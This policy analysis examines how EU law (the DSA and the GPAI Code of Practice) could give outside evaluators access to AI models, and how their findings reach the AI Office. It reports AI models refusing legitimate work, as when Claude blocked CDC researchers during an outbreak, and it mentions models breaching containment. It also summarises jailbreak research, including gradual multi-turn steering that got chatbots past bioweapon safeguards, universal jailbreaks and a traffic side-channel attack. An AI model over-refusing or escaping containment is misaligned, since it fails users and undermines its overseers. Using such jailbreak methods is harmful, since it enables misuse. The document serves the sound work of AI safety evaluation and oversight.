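Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 conversations in which someone asks a model how to vote, and the model gives a wrong deadline in 20 of them, or 2%. That rate alone doesn't show how serious the problem is. If the company's records show that users held 1.5 million such conversations in the month before an election, she can estimate that the model gave 30,000 wrong answers, with a range of about 20,000 to 46,000 from sampling error alone. The estimate also assumes that her questions resemble those users ask, and she would need a sample of real conversations to check that.

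Even then, she would not know how many people missed the deadline, because some would have checked it elsewhere. Data on whether users clicked through to an official website would help her estimate the number, and testing could not replace that data.

The regimes also cover different risks. The Code centres on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, while the DSA is mainly concerned with what a service does to its users and to society. They overlap most on manipulation. A sociologist whose study of discrimination falls outside Measure 3.5 could still have a claim under the DSA, which expressly covers effects on the right to non-discrimination. That claim would help her study the answers a designated chatbot gives its users, but not a recruitment tool that an employer had built on the same model, because the tool is a separate service that the Commission has not designated.

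### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to come under the DSA's stricter rules (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). The DSA has no category for AI services, so the Commission based the designation on ChatGPT's web search function. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users of that function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. The extra duties apply from January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, and the Irish regulator will help supervise them.

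No other chatbot had followed by mid-October, when Peers (2026) last updated *Digital Services Act*, his summary of the law. But some AI features were already covered because they belong to a designated service. AlgorithmWatch has sent Google a request about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. It wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the summary, because news publishers depend on that traffic. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* gives the example of a mistaken summary that named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor after he had left office.

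Researchers could ask OpenAI for the same kind of data from January. They might request:

- which websites ChatGPT cites, and how often users click on them;
- the results of tests in which OpenAI showed different versions of a feature to different users;
- how often its filters block conversations about suicide, and how often they block harmless ones by mistake;
- how it chooses which advertisements to show.

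The public-data route will probably yield much less. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that researchers will have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Public data on a social network includes millions of posts, but most chatbot conversations are private, so researchers will mainly get material that users have chosen to share.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Many conversations never involve a web search, and the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine observe that the Commission does not appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions, and they argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. They also mention a contrary precedent, in which the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging. If the chat function falls outside the designation,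 OpenAI could refuse to share data about a teenager's long conversation with ChatGPT about self-harm unless ChatGPT had searched the web during it.

The wider reading is more persuasive because users move between searching and chatting in the same window, often without noticing, and the same model writes the answers. A risk assessment that covered only the answers that used search would miss much of how the search function affects people. OpenAI may still contest this, and the courts could take years to settle it.

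A vetted researcher's request for the model itself would probably fail. Article 40 does not define "data", and a model's weights are a file of numbers that OpenAI holds, so she could argue that the weights qualify. But the examples in the delegated act are records and documents about a service, not a working copy of the system behind it, and OpenAI could argue that releasing the weights would endanger its security and trade secrets. She would do better to ask for the results of tests that OpenAI has already run, and to apply under Measure 3.5 to run her own.

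Privacy is harder to protect in private conversations than in public posts. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and may be recognisable even after their names are removed. The regulator could require researchers to work in a secure environment and let them take out only aggregate results. It could also ask OpenAI to sort the conversations by topic first, but the researchers would then depend on the company's classification, which they might want to check.

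### Whether evaluators should have a legal right to access

Platform researchers were once in much the same position as AI evaluators are now. Before the DSA, independent research either took place in a legal grey zone, with a risk of retaliation, or depended on close collaboration with the platforms, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*. Platforms later became less cooperative. Goanta and Iamnitchi recall that X began to charge high prices for its data and that Meta shut down CrowdTangle, which many researchers had relied on. An AI company could withdraw from the Code just as easily, and evaluators would then lose their claim to access its models.

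The proposals for outside bodies to approve, accredit or fund evaluators would provide part of an alternative, but they mainly concern who chooses or checks the evaluators. A right modelled on Article 40 would also require companies to give the people chosen access. The AI Office or another public body would vet applicants and send the company a binding request. The company could ask for changes only on listed grounds, and the Commission could fine it for refusing.

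The most serious objection to a right to model access is that a leaked model without safeguards could do more harm than leaked platform data. Companies can also act quickly on suspicious account activity, whereas a regulator might approve a researcher based on paperwork and discover misuse too late. But a right to access does not have to give everyone the same access. Legislators could start with access to the public version of a model and its chains of thought, and let the regulator require a controlled interface or a secure room for anything more dangerous, as regulators can already do for platform data.

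Delay is nearly as big a problem. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If an application to study the July model had taken 33 weeks, it would have succeeded the following spring, when few people might still be using that model. Copying the DSA's procedure would therefore be a mistake. A regulator could instead approve an evaluator for two years to test any company's models, so that she could begin on the day of a release. Article 40 limits approval to a single project because each project exposes different personal data, which is mostly not a concern when an evaluator brings her own test questions.

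A model is also easier to describe in a request than a company's records. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that platforms worried about "fishing expeditions" under Article 40, while researchers worried that they would have to specify exactly what data they wanted before seeing it. An evaluator only needs to name the model, the version and the amount of use. Companies could still object to vague projects, but would have less reason to.

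If researchers had a legal right to model access, regulators would need many more expert staff. The Irish regulator already handles most of the large platforms, and the AI Office has few people who work on safety. Large universities would probably cope with the paperwork, but the people best at breaking models often work alone and may find it harder, so a legal right should supplement Measure 3.5, not replace it. The DSA similarly offers an easier route to public data alongside the demanding one for internal data.

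The US government has already gone to court on X's side over a fine that partly concerned researchers' access to public posts. It would probably object more strongly to a law that forced American companies to open their most capable models to people chosen by a European regulator. Companies that now accept the Code might also give evaluators only what the law required, even though some currently offer more. These are reasons to keep any duty to provide access narrow, but they apply to almost any binding rule on the largest AI companies.

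A smaller reform would avoid some of these difficulties. The Commission could invite outside researchers to propose tests for its own evaluations under Article 92, publish the proposals it accepts, and appoint the researchers who made the best ones as experts. The Commission would have to justify each evaluation, so the reform could not support open-ended research. The experts could publish their findings only if their duty of confidentiality were relaxed.

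## What outside testing adds to monitoring, and how a finding leads to action

Signatories already have to monitor their own models after release, so opening those models to outsiders is worth the cost and the danger only if outsiders add something. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Companies' own monitoring misses some serious flaws.
2. Independent testers find some of the flaws that companies miss.
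3. Testing after release finds flaws that earlier testing could not.
4. Somebody acts on the findings.

All four have to hold, because an outsider's report is of little use to the company if it already knew the findings, or to the public if everyone ignores them.

### Three findings from 2025 and 2026

*Whisper Leak* (2025) describes how an eavesdropper could guess what people were discussing with a chatbot, even over an encrypted connection. Chatbots usually send their answers in small pieces, and the size and timing of the pieces reveal something about the topic. The researchers worked at Microsoft, so they were outsiders to every provider except Microsoft. They needed only ordinary access and a recording of the network traffic. In June 2025, they warned 28 providers of AI models. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral AI in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers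 declined to fix it, and several had not replied when the researchers published in November.

The networking company Cisco tested whether chatbots would discuss biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, its researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by steering the conversation gradually, with success rates as high as 88%. This method requires only an ordinary account. The article also reports that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons after a model upgrade, and that biology experts judged some of the answers "dangerously accurate". But stricter safeguards can also block legitimate users, as when Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control during a hantavirus outbreak.

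In the most disputed case, the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch by Anthropic because of an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks, AI Frontiers reports. But the security expert Kate Moussouris says the alleged jailbreak amounted to asking the model to fix code, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models. The testers had taken open-source code with known flaws, added new, deliberately flawed code, and asked Fable 5 and two other Anthropic models to review it for security problems. Programmers make requests like this every day, so if Moussouris is right, the testers saw the model working as intended.

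Public access was enough to make all three discoveries, but not to determine how serious the Cisco and Fable 5 findings were. Under Measure 3.5, an evaluator could have given the same code to a version of Fable 5 without cyber safeguards. If that version had written working attacks while the public one only pointed out and fixed the flaws, the comparison would have shown that the safeguards worked. If both had written attacks, the government would have had a much stronger case. Cisco's result would need a similar comparison.

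Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. They consider these valuable but insufficient, partly because outsiders often cannot tell whether a result would hold under other conditions.

### What companies miss

A company's logs record only what somebody has tried, and a successful jailbreak may look like an ordinary conversation. Staff who designed a safeguard are also likely to test it against the attacks they already had in mind. Whisper Leak is good evidence that these limits matter, because several companies with large security teams fixed the problem only after somebody told them about it.

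OpenAI evidently expects outsiders to find problems too. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty* doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak, one that gets the model to answer all of OpenAI's biological test questions, from $25,000 to $50,000. The offer covered GPT-5.5 until 27 July 2026 and covers GPT-5.6 from then on. A bounty is also a cheap way to look confident, though, since it costs little if nobody wins.

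Published cases can show that a company's monitoring misses flaws, but not how often. The public hears about these misses when outsiders publish them, but seldom hears about flaws the company found and fixed itself.

Companies could estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered by comparing the flaws their staff find with those outsiders find. Suppose a company's staff find 40 flaws and outsiders find 20, including 10 that the staff also found. The staff have found half of the flaws that the outsiders found. If the two groups searched independently, the staff have probably found about half of all the flaws, which would make 80 in total and leave 30 that nobody has found. The true number would probably be higher, because both groups tend to find the easy flaws first. Any company that runs a bounty and marks duplicate reports has some of the data for this calculation, and the AI Office could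 ask for it.

### What outsiders find

Outsiders can almost certainly break these models. AI Frontiers reports that one of its authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute broke every system it tested. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, and open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

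If every model can be jailbroken, a company learns very little from one more jailbreak, because it should have assumed its model could be broken when it set its safety margin. A finding is more useful if it shows how long the attack took, how many kinds of request it works for and what the model could do once jailbroken.

Outsiders can also compare companies, which no company can do well from its own logs. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on the four risks that every signatory must examine. They asked each of 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks in several altered forms. Four of these forms changed the wording, tone or framing, or asked the model to reconsider. Another placed the request in a simulated job with documents, earlier messages and pressure to finish the task. On their dashboard, where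 100 is the safest score, models from three signatories of the Code scored 73.5 (Anthropic), 67.5 (OpenAI) and 17.9 (Mistral AI).

When Emmerson and colleagues counted only each model's worst answer to each question, scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Some of this drop comes from the scoring method. If a model gave safe answers at random 80% of the time, it would average 80 across five forms of each question, but its worst-case score would be about 33. The worst-case score is still relevant to misuse, because an attacker can keep rephrasing a question until one version works. The group also warns that its benchmarks cover the risks unevenly, and human reviewers found that 17% of the sampled rewrites no longer tested the original harm.

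### Why testing before release is not enough

Some flaws exist only in a running service. Whisper Leak depended on how providers sent answers over the internet, so nobody could have found it by testing a model in isolation. Products also change after release, and Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its software or its users' behaviour can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. Attackers also invent new methods after release, and a company can hardly have thousands of people try them before launch.

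Most of the published jailbreaks do not fit this description, however. The ones AI Frontiers describes used techniques that were already public, and Cisco needed only five turns. Testers with more time could probably have found these jailbreaks before release, when a fix would have protected everyone. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, found a weakness that OpenAI corrected before launching the model.

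The safer premise is therefore that later testing finds flaws that earlier testing *did not* find. This justifies testing after release, but it also means that a company should not offer such access as a substitute for longer testing beforehand. This matters most for open-weight models, because the company cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

### Whether anyone acts

Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Scores on capability benchmarks explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance, so more capable models are not necessarily more resistant. Davies credits the improvement to engineering effort. Outside tests probably prompted some of that effort, though their influence is hard to separate from that of companies' own testing.

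The response to *Whisper Leak* was much less consistent. The researchers warned 28 providers and name four that fixed the flaw. They waited about five months to publish. Under the Code's usual limit on delays, they could have published by mid-August 2025, before Mistral AI and Microsoft had fixed anything.

Fixing one model's safeguards, even quickly, may achieve little if attackers can switch to another company's model. FAR.AI, a research organisation that compares models' safeguards, makes this argument in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, describing frontier AI as only as safe as its weakest model. The argument is strongest for abilities that several models share. If only one model can break into a well-defended network, fixing its safeguards removes the danger for a while.

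Acting too quickly on a finding is also a risk. If Moussouris's account of Fable 5 is accurate, customers lost access to a useful model because officials misunderstood a test. Someone competent should check a finding before anyone decides what to do.

### From a finding to an updated Model Report

Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the company is the first to make that check. Companies that sign the Code promise to use the results of post-market monitoring in their continuing risk assessment, and to investigate further if the results warrant it. They must then judge whether the risk is still acceptable under Measure 4.1.

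Suppose a company's next risk tier for cyberattacks begins at a score of 50%. Before release, its model scored 38%, and the company added a safety margin of 10 points for measurement errors and other uncertainties. This brought the total to 48%, below the tier, so the company judged the risk acceptable. An evaluator with better tools then gets the same model to score 44%. With the same margin, the total is 54%, and the risk is no longer acceptable.

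The company might reply that the margin was meant to cover this kind of error. With a better measurement, it could argue for a margin of 5 points, which would lower the total to 49%. That might be reasonable, but the company would need to show that no other evaluator is likely to find another six points. It would also have changed its reason for considering the model safe, and it should tell the AI Office about that change.

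If the risk is not acceptable, Measure 4.2 commits the company to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, as necessary, and to assess the risk again. Under Measure 7.6, it must also update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification "has been materially undermined". The original report must describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, so the company can check the finding against them.

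Under the Code, the update is due within a "reasonable amount of time". The only fixed deadline comes at the end, when the company has five business days to give the AI Office a "confirmed" update, one that has passed the company's own approval procedure. The dates below show how this could work for a finding that leads to a new assessment.

| Step | Example date in 2027 | Time limit in the Code |
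|---|---|---|
| The evaluator reports her finding | 11 January | None |
| The company reproduces it and decides that its justification no longer holds | 5 February | None |
| The evaluator can publish | 23 February | Usually after 30 business days |
| The company finishes 20 business days of new tests | 5 March | A "reasonable amount of time" |
| Management approves the updated report | 15 March | None |
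| The AI Office receives it | 22 March | Five business days after approval |

The process takes ten weeks, and the AI Office could read about the flaw in a newspaper almost four weeks before it receives the company's report. A company that wanted more time could approve the report later, although a long delay would be hard to call reasonable.

If a deliberate change to a model triggers a paperwork update, the Code requires the company to finish the update before releasing the change. That rule doesn't apply here because the evaluator's finding triggered the update, so the company can tighten its filters at once.

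### The reporting gap

In its Model Report, the company must tell the AI Office what access and resources the evaluators it appointed under Appendix 3.5 received (Measure 7.3), and whether and how their input affected its decision to proceed (Measure 7.2). The Model Report must also cover any available reports by these evaluators (Measure 7.4). None of these provisions mentions evaluators who get access after release under Measure 3.5.

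The AI Office may still learn of outside testers' results. Measure 7.3 also calls for "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", which is not limited to tests that the company ran or ordered. An updated report must also include a changelog explaining why it was updated, so a company that rewrote its cyber assessment because of an outsider's test could not honestly omit that test.

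But the office would get the company's description of the test rather than the evaluator's own report. The office might read that an outside test "produced a somewhat higher score" without learning that the evaluator had only three days and thought the true score was higher still. If she had worked under Appendix 3.5, the company would have had to describe her access and provide her report, as far as confidentiality allowed.

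The gap is wider when the company concludes that a finding changes nothing, because it then has no reason to update the report. Signatories update the reports on their most capable models every six months, but they can skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. Discovering a flaw that was there from the start does not change the model, so the company could dismiss a serious finding without telling the AI Office about it.

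The drafters may have wanted to spare companies from attaching a hundred reports of uneven quality. A narrower rule could avoid that by having companies list each post-release finding they received in one line, with their response, and attach the full report only where they disagreed with a finding about one of the four compulsory risks. The AI Office might be able to introduce this without rewriting the Code, since signatories accept that the chapter should be read together with the office's guidance on the AI Act. Until then, an evaluator can ask for her access agreement to require the company to forward her report. The company could also appoint her under Appendix 3.5 when it repeats its assessment, which would bring her new report within Measure 7.4.

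### Other routes to the AI Office

An evaluator who doubts that the company will pass on her finding might look for an official channel to report it herself. Several exist, but none was designed for evaluators.

| Route | Who can use it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Anyone | AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but not the duties of model providers |
| Complaint channel for downstream providers | Companies that build an AI system on somebody else's model | The duties of model providers |
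| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the provider | Breaches of the AI Act |
| Alert from the scientific panel | The panel | A concrete risk at EU level, or a model that meets the conditions for systemic risk |
| Serious incident report | The provider | Actual harm that involves the model |

The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of model providers, so an evaluator cannot use it to report that a company assessed its model's cyber risks badly. She might be able to use it to report that a chatbot manipulated its users in a way the Act prohibits, because that complaint would concern the chatbot as an AI system.

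The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a separate form for complaints about Articles 53 to 55. Only downstream providers may use it, and they must explain why they qualify. A security firm that sells a product built on the model could complain about a flaw it found while testing, but a university laboratory could do so only if it also provided an AI system that used the model.

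Both forms require a name and contact details. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports, but only from people with a professional connection to the provider. These include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). An evaluator the provider hired before release probably counts as a contractor. An evaluator who applied for free access after release has a much weaker case because she does no work for the provider, though she could cite her access agreement as evidence of a professional connection.

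The scientific panel is more promising. The Commission appointed its 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The panel has to give the facts and its reasons, and it may include information it gathered on its own initiative, which could be an outside evaluator's report. The Commission may then use its investigative powers but does not have to.

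An evaluator cannot require the panel to consider her finding, so it helps to know a member. The European Commission's *AI Act Scientific Panel* lists Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, Michael Chen of METR and Zhijing Jin, one of Emmerson's co-authors, among the members. Established evaluators will therefore find it easier to get a finding considered than a doctoral student with no contacts will. The Commission publishes members' declarations of interest, so others can at least see these connections.

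The panel has already influenced one investigation by contributing questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November 2026). The office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the breach had affected the EU and what the company had changed as a result. The questions followed incidents that the companies had already disclosed, so this case does not show how the panel would treat a flaw that only an outsider knew about.

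Serious incidents have the strictest deadlines. The Code gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. An evaluator's finding usually falls outside these rules because a successful test harms nobody. It might count as a "near miss", which the Code gives as an example of a reason to update a Model Report, but near misses have no reporting deadline of their own.

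In practice, the evaluator's best option may be to email her report to the AI Office and keep a copy. The office does not have to reply, but it could send the company a request for information about the finding. The company would risk a fine if it gave a misleading answer.

### The dispute over external assessment

While the Code was still in draft, companies and researchers debated how much outside testing should be compulsory. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, written for the Berlin technology policy think tank interface, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued that outside assessment before release should be the default, with an exemption only if a company could not find a qualified assessor in a four-week search.

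They compared a company that evaluates its own model to someone who writes a test and then grades it. EU law already requires outside checks on syringes and boilers, and yearly ones on the largest online platforms. They also argued that small companies suffer most without such checks. A start-up cannot force a large AI provider to prove that its model is safe, so the start-up has to take the risk or pay for tests itself. The provider could easily afford an assessment.

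Some of their evidence for outside assessment is weaker than it looks. Enron and Wirecard, which they cite as examples of what happens when companies check themselves, both had outside auditors who approved false accounts. Those scandals support strict rules on independence more than outside assessment as such. Boeing, which they also cite, is a better example, because American regulators had let the company's own employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX. Their comparison with boilers is also limited, because engineers agree far more closely on what makes a boiler safe than evaluators do on what makes a model safe.

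Two industry submissions from 2025 took the opposite view. Neither names an author, but the German parliament's lobbying register attributes both to Microsoft's German subsidiary, which sent them to the economics ministry on 10 February and 8 April (Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2025)).

In the February submission, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, Microsoft objected to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access, along with time, computing budgets and engineering support on request. It said companies normally give access only to selected assessors under strict security and confidentiality rules. It preferred methods that do not depend on such access, including external research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties.

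In April, in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft asked the drafters to make external assessment optional both before and after release. It pointed out that a recital in the AI Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing, and argued that there were few expert assessors and no agreed standards for judging them. Microsoft wanted the Code to encourage external assessment before release only if the model posed new risks, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and the company could find a qualified assessor.

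Microsoft was right that the Act itself does not require outside testers. Its point about standards was also fair at the time, but it has become weaker since the European Commission began developing requirements for evaluators in 2026. The condition about expertise is harder to defend, because Microsoft had plenty of security experts in June 2025 and its service still needed a fix for Whisper Leak. Outsiders are useful even to an expert company because they try different things and have no product to launch. Microsoft made a better point when it warned that rigid credential requirements, such as a doctorate, could exclude good assessors with unusual backgrounds.

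The final Code is closer to what Soder and Oueslati wanted. Outside evaluation before release is the default, and the Code's example of an early search, a public call open for 20 business days, matches their four weeks. Access after release remained a commitment, though the text now calls for "adequate" access, and companies are otherwise largely free to choose how they monitor their models. Microsoft had asked the drafters to remove near misses from the chapter and merely encourage companies to consider harmful manipulation. The drafters kept both in the chapter, and Microsoft still signed the Code.

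Whisper Leak supports part of Microsoft's case, since ordinary research and responsible disclosure were enough to get four companies to fix the flaw. The same approach could not determine whether Fable 5 gave attackers real help, because that would require access to a version with fewer safeguards.
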